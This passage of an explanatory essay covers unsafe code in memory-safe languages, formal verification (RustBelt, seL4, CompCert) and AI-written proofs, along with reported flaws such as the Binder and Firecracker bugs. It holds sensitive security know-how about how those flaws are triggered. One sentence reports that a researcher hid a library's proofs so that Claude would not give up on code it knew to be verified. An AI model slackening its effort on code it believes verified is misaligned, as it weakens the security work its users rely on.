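Rust's package tool, Cargo, had a serious flaw that involved no memory error. *Rust for Secure Backend Development* (2026) cites it as CVE-2022-46176. When Cargo downloaded packages over SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections, it didn't check the server's key, so an attacker who could intercept the connection could pose as the server and supply different code. Some users were exposed even though they hadn't chosen SSH for their packages, because they had set the version-control program Git to use it in place of ordinary web connections. Cargo's developers could have made their download function require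 a value that only a successful key check can create, and the compiler would then have rejected any code that skipped the check. But they would first have had to recognise that the check was necessary.

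## Unsafe code inside memory-safe languages

Every widely used memory-safe language lets programmers bypass its checks, as Rust does with `unsafe` blocks. Code that the compiler has checked is therefore free of memory errors only if the code it has not checked is correct.

### Why languages have escape hatches

A device driver controls hardware by writing to fixed memory addresses, and no compiler can determine from the source code how the hardware will respond. Carlini and colleagues call such operations unavoidable in a virtual machine monitor, the program that runs several customers' virtual computers on one physical machine. Many programs also call C libraries that nobody has rewritten, and Rust's compiler can't check the C code.

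Speed is another reason to use unsafe code, though a weaker one, because compilers already remove many bounds checks they can show are unnecessary. Some data structures also don't fit the ownership rules. In a doubly linked list, for example, both neighbours of an element point to it, so it has no obvious single owner.

Rust's `unsafe` keyword permits five things that the compiler otherwise forbids:

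- following a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address
- calling a function marked `unsafe`, which includes most C functions
- using a global variable that the program can change
- reading a field of a union, a piece of memory that can hold one of several types
- promising that a type has a property the compiler can't check, such as being safe to share between threads

The other checks still apply inside an `unsafe` block. `v[i]` stops the program if `i` is out of range, and the compiler rejects code that reads a variable after its value has moved elsewhere.

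Other languages mark their escape hatches less consistently:

| Language | Escape hatch | What it permits | What a reviewer can search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | `unsafe` | Raw pointers, calls into C | The keyword, at each use |
| Java | Native interface (JNI) | Calls into C and C++ | Methods marked `native`; the C code is in other files |
| Java | `sun.misc.Unsafe` | Reads and writes at any address | Uses of the class |
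| Go | `unsafe` package, cgo | Converting between pointer types, calls into C | An import line at the top of the file |
| C# | `unsafe` blocks | Pointer arithmetic | The keyword, plus a compiler setting |
| C# | P/Invoke | Calls into C | An attribute on the function; no `unsafe` keyword needed |

Python has one too, a module called `ctypes` that lets a script read and write raw memory.

### The conditional guarantee

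Suppose a program $P$ consists of safe code $S$ and unsafe parts $U_1,\dots,U_n$, which include any foreign libraries. Let $R$ be the runtime, the support code that runs alongside the program, and let $K$ be the compiler. With $\mathrm{Viol}$ again meaning a memory error, the guarantee is

$$\vdash S\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Sound}(U_1)\wedge\dots\wedge\mathrm{Sound}(U_n)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Correct}(R,K)\ \Rightarrow\ \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s).$$

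Unsafe code is sound if no safe code can make it cause a memory error, whatever arguments the safe code passes and whatever order it makes calls in. Soundness is another universal claim, so passing tests can't prove it.

The compiler checks only $\vdash S$. Everything else on the left, along with the processor, belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee doesn't cover. Böhme points out that Rust doesn't prevent memory corruption in calls to unsafe C libraries or in exchanges with hardware. Runtimes can also be faulty. Java's standard runtime is written largely in C++, and the runtime of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, had a buffer overflow.

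*RUDRA* emphasises that a single fault in unsafe code is enough to void the guarantee of memory safety. If a program has 100 unsafe parts and each has a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are sound is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Even if some parts are unsound, the program might still have no memory errors, because its safe code may never use those parts in a way that triggers a fault.

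### How safe code can break an unsafe block

This Rust module stores a message of up to 64 bytes:

```rust
pub struct Message { buf: [u8; 64], len: usize }   // len is at most 64

impl Message {
    pub fn new(src: &[u8]) -> Option<Message> {
        if src.len() > 64 { return None; }
        let mut buf = [0; 64];
        buf[..src.len()].copy_from_slice(src);
        Some(Message { buf, len: src.len() })
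    }
    pub fn text(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { self.buf.get_unchecked(..self.len) }   // no bounds check
    }
}
```

The `unsafe` block is correct. Only `new` sets `len`, and it refuses anything over 64 bytes. Now a colleague adds a function to the same module:

```rust
    pub fn set_len(&mut self, n: usize) { self.len = n; }
```

The code that sets the length contains no unsafe operation, and the compiler accepts it. But if a caller sets the length to 200 and then asks for the text, the result includes 136 bytes from beyond the end of the 64-byte buffer. Because the change doesn't touch the `unsafe` block, a reviewer who searches the change for the word `unsafe` will find nothing.

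The block's correctness therefore depends on all the code that can change `len`. Because the field is private, only code in this module can change it directly, and outside code can break the rule only if the module offers a function like `set_len`. If the field were public, code anywhere in the program could break the rule.

Mistakes of this kind make up a large share of Rust's memory errors. Song and Chen, in *Rethinking Toolchain Design for Rust*, classified 70 memory bugs from ten applications by where the mistake was and where it took effect:

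| Mistake | Effect | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe code | Unsafe code | 31 |
| Unsafe code | Unsafe code | 23 |
| Unsafe code | Safe code | 15 |
| Safe code | Safe code | 1 |

In 31 cases (44%), someone reading only the unsafe code would have seen where the damage happened but not the mistake that caused it. Song and Chen still consider the checks in stable versions of Rust very effective, because practically all the bugs involved unsafe code somewhere.

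In December 2025, the Linux kernel's developers assigned the first CVE identifier for Rust code in the kernel, CVE-2025-68260, to a flaw of this sort in the Rust version of Binder, which passes messages between Android programs. An unsafe call removed an element from a linked list, and the developers justified it in a comment on the grounds that the element was either in that list or in no list. But a safe function elsewhere moved all the elements to a temporary list, released the lock and then went through them one by one. Another thread could meanwhile remove an element from the temporary list. Both threads then changed the same pointers, which corrupted memory and could crash the kernel. The developers fixed the flaw by changing the safe function and left the unsafe call as it was.

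Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, noted that the developers had assigned 159 identifiers to flaws in C code on the same day. The kernel contains far more C than Rust, so those counts alone don't show which language is safer.

Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, is written in Rust and had a flaw that looks even more like `set_len`. Each virtual machine, or guest, exchanges data with its virtual devices through queues in memory, and the guest chooses a queue's size before it activates the device. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the guest could still change the size after activation, which led to accesses outside the guest's memory. Code that relied on the original size was apparently no longer safe once the size changed. According to Firecracker's release notes, the repaired version rejects these changes, as an older interface to the same devices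 already did.

AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) explains that an attacker with full control of a guest could crash the monitor and might be able to run code on the host machine, though only under further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The faulty interface was off by default, and AWS reports that none of its own services were affected.

### How RustBelt proves a library safe to use

The usual proof of type soundness can't cover `Message`, because the type rules don't establish that an unchecked access stays in bounds. Ralf Jung, Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Robbert Krebbers and Derek Dreyer solved this problem in 2018 with RustBelt, a machine-checked proof for a simplified version of Rust.

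RustBelt gives each type a meaning that doesn't depend on who wrote the code. The meaning specifies which values belong to the type and what a program may do with the memory behind them. For `Message`, it would be "64 bytes that this owner may use, and a number no greater than 64". Write $\models e:\tau$ if running $e$ never causes a memory error and any result fits the meaning of $\tau$. The proof then has three parts:

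1. For safe code, $\vdash e:\tau$ implies $\models e:\tau$. The researchers proved this once for each type rule, so it covers every safe program.
2. For a library with unsafe internals, a person proves $\models$ for each public function by hand.
3. Pieces that satisfy $\models$ still satisfy it when a programmer combines them, so the whole program has no memory errors.

In the example, `new` passes because it returns only messages of length at most 64. `text` passes because its proof may assume such a length, which makes the unchecked access safe. `set_len` fails because it can leave the length at 200. The method therefore locates the fault in `set_len`, which contains no unsafe code. Once a library has passed, every safe program can use it without a new proof.

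The team proved the soundness of several widely used parts of Rust's standard library, including the types that let threads share data behind a lock. They also found a bug in one of the locking types. A missing restriction let safe code share data between threads that should not have had access to it at the same time, and Rust's developers added the restriction.

RustBelt's guarantee applies to the simplified language and to libraries that the researchers rewrote in it. That language leaves out several features, including panics, Rust's term for stopping with an error. When a function panics, Rust normally frees the values that the interrupted functions owned, which can make an otherwise correct unsafe block dangerous.

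### What searches of unsafe code have found

Bae and colleagues built Rudra, a tool that looks for that problem. Suppose an unsafe block copies a value out of its place in memory without marking the original as moved, then passes the copy to a function that the caller supplied. The program now has two owners for one value. If the function returns normally, the block can safely put a new value in the old place. If the function panics, Rust frees the value twice, which can corrupt memory. Rudra also looks for unsafe code that relies on a caller's function behaving sensibly, and for incorrect declarations of which types threads may share.

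In 2021 the team ran Rudra on the public registry of Rust packages. According to Georgia Tech, where they worked, Rudra analysed 43,000 packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs. Two were in the standard library and one was in the official `futures` package, and Rudra also detected a problem in the compiler. The scan took 6.5 hours, and the 264 bugs made up just over half of all memory-safety bugs reported to Rust's advisory database since 2016. sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary* records that independent reviewers reproduced the results.

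This works out at about one bug per 160 packages, which is a minimum because Rudra recognises only a few patterns. *MirChecker* describes another analyser, which tracks numerical values and pointers, and reports 33 previously unknown bugs in 12 packages, 16 of them memory-safety errors. Both tools raise false alarms. In *CULPA*, Chen, Lu and colleagues criticise earlier analysers for targeting particular patterns, and instead start from the conditions that each unsafe operation requires.

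Carlini and colleagues report that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a memory-corruption flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw is in an unsafe operation and lets a malicious guest write to the memory of the monitor's process on the host. Cloud companies rely on the monitor to keep hostile customers apart. An attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the process, but the model failed to build an exploit that took control of it.

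They did not name the monitor, because its developers had not yet patched the flaw. AWS published its Firecracker bulletin on the same day, 7 April 2026, and thanked Anthropic for the report. The two descriptions are consistent, but neither publication states that they refer to the same flaw.

Google concluded that attackers could not have exploited the overflow in CrabbyAVIF, Android's image library, on devices that use the hardened memory allocator. That allocator places inaccessible memory next to large buffers, so the overflow would have crashed the program before it could damage other data. This defence also works for C, so it doesn't depend on Rust's memory-safety guarantee.

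### A hole in the compiler

Some memory errors need no unsafe code at all. Rust's developers have known since 2015 about a soundness bug in the compiler, and it was still open ten years later. It involves functions like this one:

```rust
fn stretch<'a, 'b, T>(_: &'a &'b (), v: &'b T) -> &'a T { v }
```

The names `'a` and `'b` are lifetimes, the periods during which references are valid. The function takes a reference valid for `'b` and returns it as valid for `'a`. This is harmless if `'b` lasts at least as long as `'a`, which the unused first argument is meant to ensure. That argument is a reference, valid for `'a`, to another reference valid for `'b`, and no reference may outlive what it refers to.

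The compiler stops enforcing this condition when a programmer stores the function in a variable of a slightly different type. A call through that variable can then make the compiler treat a short-lived reference as valid forever, even after the program has freed the memory it points to. In 2024 a package called cve-rs used this to produce buffer overflows and uses of freed memory without the `unsafe` keyword.

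Hardly anyone would write such code by accident, so the bug barely weakens the evidence that Rust prevents ordinary mistakes. The bug matters more if the programmer might be an attacker. A company that accepts Rust code from strangers can't conclude that the code is memory-safe just because it compiles and contains no `unsafe`.

### Whether reviewers can concentrate on the unsafe parts

Defenders of Rust reply that unsafe code is a small part of most programs, and that reviewers can find it by searching for the word `unsafe`. Android's figures support this. According to Vander Stoep, about 4% of Android's 5 million lines of Rust, or some 200,000 lines, are inside `unsafe` blocks. If those lines had as many flaws per line as Android's older C and C++, people would eventually find about 200 memory errors in them. They had found one, although the code's age and stricter review account for part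 of that gap.

Many more Rust packages depend on unsafe code than contain it. The Rust Foundation reported in 2024 that about 19% of packages with a significant amount of code use the `unsafe` keyword, and that 34% directly call another package that does. A 2020 study by Ana Nora Evans, Bradford Campbell and Mary Lou Soffa followed the whole chain of calls and found that fewer than 30% of packages contained unsafe code themselves, but more than half relied on it. A programmer can tell the compiler to reject every use of `unsafe` in a package, but that setting doesn't apply to the package's dependencies.

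Counting lines also understates how much code a reviewer has to trust. One line in an `unsafe` block may call a C library of 100,000 lines, none of which are included in the 4%. As `set_len` and the Binder flaw show, the mistake may also be in safe code nearby. A reviewer therefore has to read each module that contains unsafe code, along with any foreign code it calls. That is usually still much less than the whole program, which the reviewer would have to read if it were written in C.

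Miri, an interpreter for Rust, can do some of this work. It stops a program that accesses memory outside a buffer, uses freed memory or has a data race. It also enforces the rules about which pointers may refer to the same memory at the same time, which ordinary sanitizers don't check. But Miri detects only errors that occur during a run, so a test that calls `set_len(10)` will pass even though one that calls `set_len(200)` and then `text` would fail. Miri is also slow, and it can't run most C code.

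Kani, a bounded checker that Amazon develops, treats the length as an unknown and considers all its possible values at once. It would report that 65 is already too large. It generally needs a limit on how many times a loop repeats. It also doesn't check how threads interact, so it would not have found the race in Binder.

Like RustBelt, other verifiers aim for a proof that covers every caller, but they work on actual Rust code. With RefinedRust, for example, a programmer has to annotate the code with conditions such as "`len` is at most 64", and the tool then helps construct a machine-checked proof. The proof still assumes that any C function the code calls behaves as described. The language rules that such a proof has to respect were also incomplete in 2025, because Rust's developers had not settled exactly when unsafe code may use two pointers to the same memory.

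## What a machine-checked proof of a program establishes

RustBelt and RefinedRust build on a method that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the late 1960s. A programmer states a precondition, which must be true when a piece of code starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. The proof shows that if the precondition is true at the start, the postcondition is true at the end. The method is simple but easy to get wrong, even for a dozen lines of C.

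### A search that should stay in bounds

This function looks for a number in a sorted array. It tracks the range of positions where the number could still be, from `lo` up to but not including `hi`, and roughly halves that range on every pass.

```c
/* precondition:  a holds n numbers in ascending order, n >= 0
   postcondition: returns a position of key, or -1 if a lacks it */
int search(const int *a, int n, int key)
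{
    int lo = 0, hi = n;
    while (lo < hi) {
        int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
        if (a[mid] == key) return mid;
        if (a[mid] < key) lo = mid + 1;   /* go on in the upper half */
        else              hi = mid;       /* go on in the lower half */
    }
    return -1;
}
```

A proof can't go through the passes one by one, because their number depends on the array. It relies instead on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. Here the invariant is that $0\le lo\le hi\le n$, and that `key` is at no position below `lo` and at none from `hi` upwards. The proof has four steps:

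1. Before the first pass, `lo` is 0 and `hi` is `n`, so the inequalities hold and the function has not excluded any position yet.
2. Suppose the invariant is true and `lo` is less than `hi`. Then $2\,lo\le lo+hi<2\,hi$, and halving gives $lo\le mid<hi$. So `mid` is a valid position, and reading `a[mid]` stays inside the array.
3. If `a[mid]` is too small, so is everything before it, because the array is in order. If it is too large, so is everything after it. Either way the function excludes only positions where `key` can't be, and the invariant is true again. The range has also shrunk, so the loop must end.
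4. When the loop ends without finding `key`, `lo` equals `hi`. The excluded positions then make up the whole array, and −1 is the right answer.

Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues explain in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* that an invariant is useful for verification if it is inductive, meaning that if it is true before one pass through the loop, it must be true before the next. The statement "`lo` is at most `n`" is true before every pass but isn't inductive, because it doesn't rule out a `hi` far beyond `n`, and the next `lo` might then be beyond `n` too. With an inductive invariant, a checker can examine the loop without looking at the rest of the program, but no algorithm can find one for every loop.

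The function still has a bug, because step 2 is true of ordinary whole numbers but not of C's `int`, which usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the array holds 1.5 billion numbers and `key` is in the upper half. The second pass starts with `lo` at 750,000,001 and `hi` at 1,500,000,000, and their sum is too large for an `int`. C leaves the result undefined, but on most machines the sum wraps round to a negative number, `mid` becomes −1,022,483,647, and the function reads memory far outside the array. Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that his version of this search in Java's standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained it too, along with a proof that the search was correct.

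Writing the midpoint as `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` fixes the function, since no intermediate result exceeds `hi`. The programmer can instead keep the old line and add to the precondition that `n` is at most 1,073,741,824. That also makes the proof correct, but every caller then has to show that its array is small enough.

Callers must also make sure the array is sorted. If it isn't, the repaired function still stays in bounds, because step 2 doesn't rely on the order, but it may return −1 for a number that is in the array. A server that used the function to look up banned users could then let a banned user in.

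### Solvers and proof checkers

Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, automate much of this work. The programmer writes the preconditions, postconditions and invariants next to the code. The verifier computes which formulas have to be true and hands them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. For step 2, the solver receives the step's negation:

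$$0\le lo<hi\le n\ \wedge\ \neg\bigl(lo\le\lfloor (lo+hi)/2\rfloor<hi\bigr)$$

If the solver shows that no values satisfy this, step 2 is true. Dafny's `int` type has no upper limit, so Dafny accepts the faulty midpoint calculation for that type. If the programmer declares a 32-bit type, Dafny reports that the sum may be out of range, and Verus does the same for Rust's 32-bit numbers.

Solvers sometimes fail to complete a proof, and the programmer then has to supply intermediate facts as annotations. According to Dafny (2025), most software developers have never encountered the logic these annotations require, so the project proposed a tool that uses a language model to add them. Anyone who relies on the verdict also has to trust the verifier and the solver, which together contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

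Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean need much less trusted code. The user has to trust only the proof checker, usually called the kernel, which may be just a few thousand lines long. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

The checker itself could have a bug, so mathematicians sometimes use several. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community ran a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis through several independent checkers. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

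A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is about the right program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions. If a language model reads the source code and describes it in Lean, it may leave out an error path, and the proof will then be about a slightly different program. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translation with fixed rules, because correcting a faulty rule corrects every translation that used it.

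*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes such a translation for cryptographic code. One of the pipeline's tools turns each Rust function into a Lean function with three possible outcomes: a value, a failure or nontermination. An overflow becomes a failure, so the proof has to rule it out.

### The seL4 microkernel

The best-known proof about a working system concerns seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine, reduced to essentials such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. In 2009 a group of researchers in Australia completed a proof in Isabelle that seL4's C code does only what an abstract specification allows:

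$$\mathrm{Behaviours}(\text{C code})\subseteq\mathrm{Behaviours}(\text{specification})$$

This property, called functional correctness, is much stronger than memory safety. It implies that the kernel never crashes or writes outside a buffer. But a kernel could meet both conditions and still give one program access to another's memory because of a wrong comparison. The seL4 proof rules this out too, if the specification forbids it. Working on the proof exposed 144 bugs in the C code.

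seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each line of C. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, or 300 verified lines per person-year, little more than one per working day. The 25 person-years include research and new tools that a second project could reuse. The group later put the cost of comparable systems at $200 to $400 per line.

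The first proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof now extends to the binary code on some processor architectures. An automatic tool checks the binary against the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler or linker. The seL4 team notes that this works at moderate optimisation levels, and that faults could remain in the assembly code, the start-up code and the cache handling, which people have reviewed by hand. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that users may also have expectations that no theorem covers yet.

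Independent tests of another verified program, the C compiler CompCert, suggest that such proofs do prevent bugs. CompCert has a proof in Rocq that its output behaves as the source code requires, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first large successes of software verification. Researchers used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to look for cases where several compilers produced programs that gave wrong results. The seL4 project quotes their finding that, as of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they couldn't find such errors, after about six processor-years of trying. The seL4 developers still test their own kernel, partly to check code that its proof assumes is correct.

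### An attack on a helicopter

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried out seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software around seL4 on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Camera software still ran on ordinary Linux, in its own compartment.

DARPA had hired a team of professional attackers, who took over the helicopter's original system without much trouble. They had six weeks to attack the rebuilt system and started with access to the compartment that held the camera software. They did not break out of that compartment or disrupt the flight control system.

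By itself, this test is another clean record, since the attackers might have succeeded in a seventh week. It is useful because they could attack everything the proof assumes to be correct, including the hardware and how the engineers had set up the compartments. It also shows that a system doesn't need a proof for every part. Nobody had verified Linux or the camera software, but an attacker who controlled both couldn't reach the flight controls.

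### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

seL4 remained exceptional for years because few organisations could afford 25 person-years for a program of its size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a different approach, which the company developed with Theorem, a firm that specialises in verification. They started with OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each entry point, the function that passes the fuzzer's bytes to a library, is already a precise test, and Anthropic and Theorem replaced its sample of inputs with all inputs up to a fixed size.

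EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the form of the result. The work produced theorems about 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. Each theorem is about one program $B$, compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. With $M$ for a mathematical model of the processor, of Linux and of a fixed amount of memory, it has the form

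$$\forall x\;\bigl(|x|<64\text{ MB}\ \Rightarrow\ B \text{ exits normally on } x \text{ in } M\bigr).$$

"Exits normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). The theorems are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler or a translation of the source into Rocq, but the model of the processor and of Linux still has to be right.

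Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's checker accepted them. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines. That is an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point, and RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* puts a typical proof at 600,000. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but a sceptical reader needs to examine only the theorem and the model, which the checker takes as given. Anthropic is publishing previously unreleased trusted components and has invited others to verify the work.

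An attempted proof can fail because the theorem is false. Suppose a decoder subtracts one from a counter, and the proof requires the counter to be at least 1 beforehand. If nothing in the program ensures this, the proof cannot get past that line, and the unproved condition identifies the inputs that cause the trouble. RBC-Ukraine lists such a flaw in decompression code, where a counter could fall below its minimum and cause an out-of-bounds write. Other flaws found include one in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML, and an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of operations on open files.

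A flaw in an image decoder best shows what proofs add to fuzzing. Triggering it took almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely test inputs that large, but a proof about all inputs under 64 MB must cover them.

Claude also repaired flaws in some programs and then proved the repaired versions correct. Those proofs give no assurance to someone who still runs the old version. The published material also includes specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct.

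### From 239 theorems to "no vulnerabilities"

Anthropic presents the work as a response to the need to prove that code is free of bugs. The theorems establish something much narrower, and the fuzz tests themselves account for part of the difference. Suppose someone had written this entry point for `handle_message` after its first repair, which limited the length to 64 but didn't compare it with the number of bytes that arrived:

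```c
int fuzz_one(const unsigned char *data, size_t size)
{
    if (size < 65) return 0;    /* skip short messages */
    handle_message(data);
    return 0;
}
```

If `process` is harmless, this function exits normally on every input, because the copy reads at most 64 bytes after the first and those bytes are always there. A proof of this would be correct, and Rocq would accept it. But the line that skips short messages acts as a precondition, and a real server may not meet it. If the server lets short messages through, the leak is still there.

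Each of the other terms in the theorem also leaves something out:

| The theorem covers | It doesn't cover |
|---|---|
| The functions that the test calls, with the test's settings | The library's other functions and settings |
| One program compiled for RISC-V | The versions for Intel and ARM processors that most people run |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs, such as the 4-gigabyte messages that wolfSSL mishandled |
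| One thread in a model of Linux | Races between threads, and faults in the real system or processor |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Leaks within a buffer, missing permission checks, weak encryption |

The last row probably matters most for software that makes decisions about access. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs, defined as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. For example, a program can give the wrong person access and still exit normally.

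Assertions can narrow this gap, but somebody has to think of them first. If a fuzz test asserts that decoding an encoded picture gives back the original, a proof that the assertion never fails establishes that the library does part of its job for every picture within the limit. The work on the 239 theorems also exposed one logic error, which let users bypass a restriction on loading files.

RBC-Ukraine reports Anthropic's statement that formal verification does not make software entirely free of errors, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in the individual proof. For users of these libraries, the theorems still show that no input under 64 MB can crash a program that meets the conditions, which no amount of fuzzing could establish.

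### Whether proofs have become affordable

In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the formal verification company Galois argues for proofs. AI models have made flaws cheap to find, and an attacker needs only one while a defender has to find them all. Finding and patching flaws faster therefore doesn't help defenders enough, but a proof removes a whole class of flaws at once. Proofs used to cost too much for most software. AI can now do the hardest and slowest part, constructing the proof, so Galois expects verification to spread.

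By early November 2026, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, which supports the first half of this argument. The second half depends on how far costs have fallen. Inc. Russia reports that the researcher Chuyue Sun and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified the protocol of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had earlier taken three specialists five months.

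A protocol is the rules for the messages that two parties exchange. A proof about it doesn't cover the rest of the app, such as how a phone stores old conversations. The two efforts may also differ in how much of the specification already existed when they began, and choosing a specification can take longer than the proof. Sun has since joined &Truth, a start-up that sells automated verification. These caveats wouldn't fully explain a difference between fifteen person-months and half a day, but they make the ratio a poor forecast for other projects.

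Other reports also suggest that AI can do more of the work of writing proofs. Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a Rocq proof that every transaction its blockchain accepts can pay its fees, and guesses that AI agents could now do more than 95% of that work. Anthropic's model produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That is evidence of an ability to sustain long work more than of skill with software, because mathematicians had agreed centuries ago on what the theorem states.

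Klaus and colleagues had more mixed results in early 2026. An AI prover completed proofs of two theorems about how a cryptographic program schedules its work, and it reliably handled branches and simple arithmetic. People still had to find the loop invariants, choose the specifications and prove the harder algebra. Two theorems are a small sample, and Anthropic's results from October suggest that AI can already do more of this work. A decoder that reads up to 64 MB uses loops, so Anthropic's proofs must have contained many invariants or something equivalent.

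The costs of seL4 and the new proofs aren't directly comparable, because proving functional correctness requires a full description of what a program should do, while proving the absence of crashes requires almost none. AI has made proofs that code won't crash cheap for more than a hundred libraries. Proofs of functional correctness still need someone to write the description, and critics worry that AI-written specifications will give developers false confidence. Even when proofs are cheap, people may not use the results, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists adoption as an obstacle separate from cost.

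### Keeping proofs current

A proof of correctness applies to one version of a program, and most programs change often. Galois calls such a proof "the last patch you need," which could be true of a program if neither it nor its environment ever changes.

A small change to a verified program can require a lot of work on its proof. When seL4's developers added a new way to grant the right to reply to a message, they changed less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year. The new feature interacted with many existing ones, and invariants that had held for the old kernel needed revision throughout the proof. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe two responses from before language models could help: estimating proof effort in advance, and generating code and proof together.

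Theorems about compiled code are even more sensitive to change. If a library's maintainers switch to a newer compiler without changing the source code, the compiler produces a different sequence of instructions, and the old theorem no longer applies. Someone then has to run the prover again. This is tolerable if the prover is a machine that has already produced a proof once, as Claude did for the programs it had patched, but the computation has to be repeated for every release that is to carry the guarantee.

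Proof tools also change. A new version of Lean may rename a lemma that a proof cites or alter what an automatic step does, and a new version of a solver may fail to solve a formula that the old one solved in a second. Klaus and colleagues ran into a related problem because the tools in their pipeline required different versions of Lean. These changes don't make an old proof false, and anyone who keeps the old checker can still check it, but the result applies only to the old code.

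Maintainers can respond by changing verified code less often. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has used formal verification on its cryptographic library, and that it updates the library cautiously because each audit takes a long time.

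## How formally verified software has failed

A proof about a program assumes that the specification covers what its users need, that the trusted computing base is correct, and that the mathematical model behaves like the real system. Each of these assumptions has failed in practice, sometimes in software whose proofs were valid.

### Properties that nobody had stated

The best-known case concerns a protocol. WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, starts a connection with a handshake of four messages, in which a phone and a router agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof, written by hand in a formal logic, that outsiders can't learn this key and that the phone and the router can each be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that let someone within radio range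 read traffic anyway:

1. The router sends the third message. The phone installs the key, starts numbering its packets and answers with the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the answer. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.

The phone encrypts packet number $n$ by combining its contents $P$ with a stream of bits $S(k,n)$, which it computes from the key $k$ and the number. The operation $\oplus$ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. After the restart, two packets have the same number, and combining their encrypted forms cancels the stream:

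$$C_1\oplus C_2=\bigl(P_1\oplus S(k,n)\bigr)\oplus\bigl(P_2\oplus S(k,n)\bigr)=P_1\oplus P_2.$$

An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out the contents of the other without learning the key. Both proved properties therefore remained true during the attack. The proof didn't model key installation, so it couldn't rule out installing the same key twice. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a proof about the repaired handshake that models key installation and packet numbers.

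In lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, the gap was a whole module. One of its main theorems is that, for any data $d$ under a gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d,\ell))=d.$$

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author had Claude attack the library. He first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the model wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completed 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on old flaws in zlib, the C library that does the same job.

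One of the flaws it found was in the module that reads ZIP archives. The module requests as much memory as the archive's header specifies for a compressed file, without checking that size against the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive whose header gives a file size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program. The mistake resembles the one in `handle_message`, and no theorem covered the module.

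The theorem above would give limited protection even if it covered the whole library, because it constrains decompression only for files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and attackers send other files. The equation would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged, which shows how little a correct and impressive-looking theorem can require of the code. lean-zip has further theorems about the compressed format.

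A specification can also contain mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Two are in the formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, and one is in a correctness proof that the documentation describes as complete. Cryspen had written that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. The two firms are in an open quarrel, so there is reason to be cautious about the count. If the specification of ML-KEM is wrong, though, a proof that the code matches it shows only that the code contains the same mistake.

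### Faults in the trusted computing base

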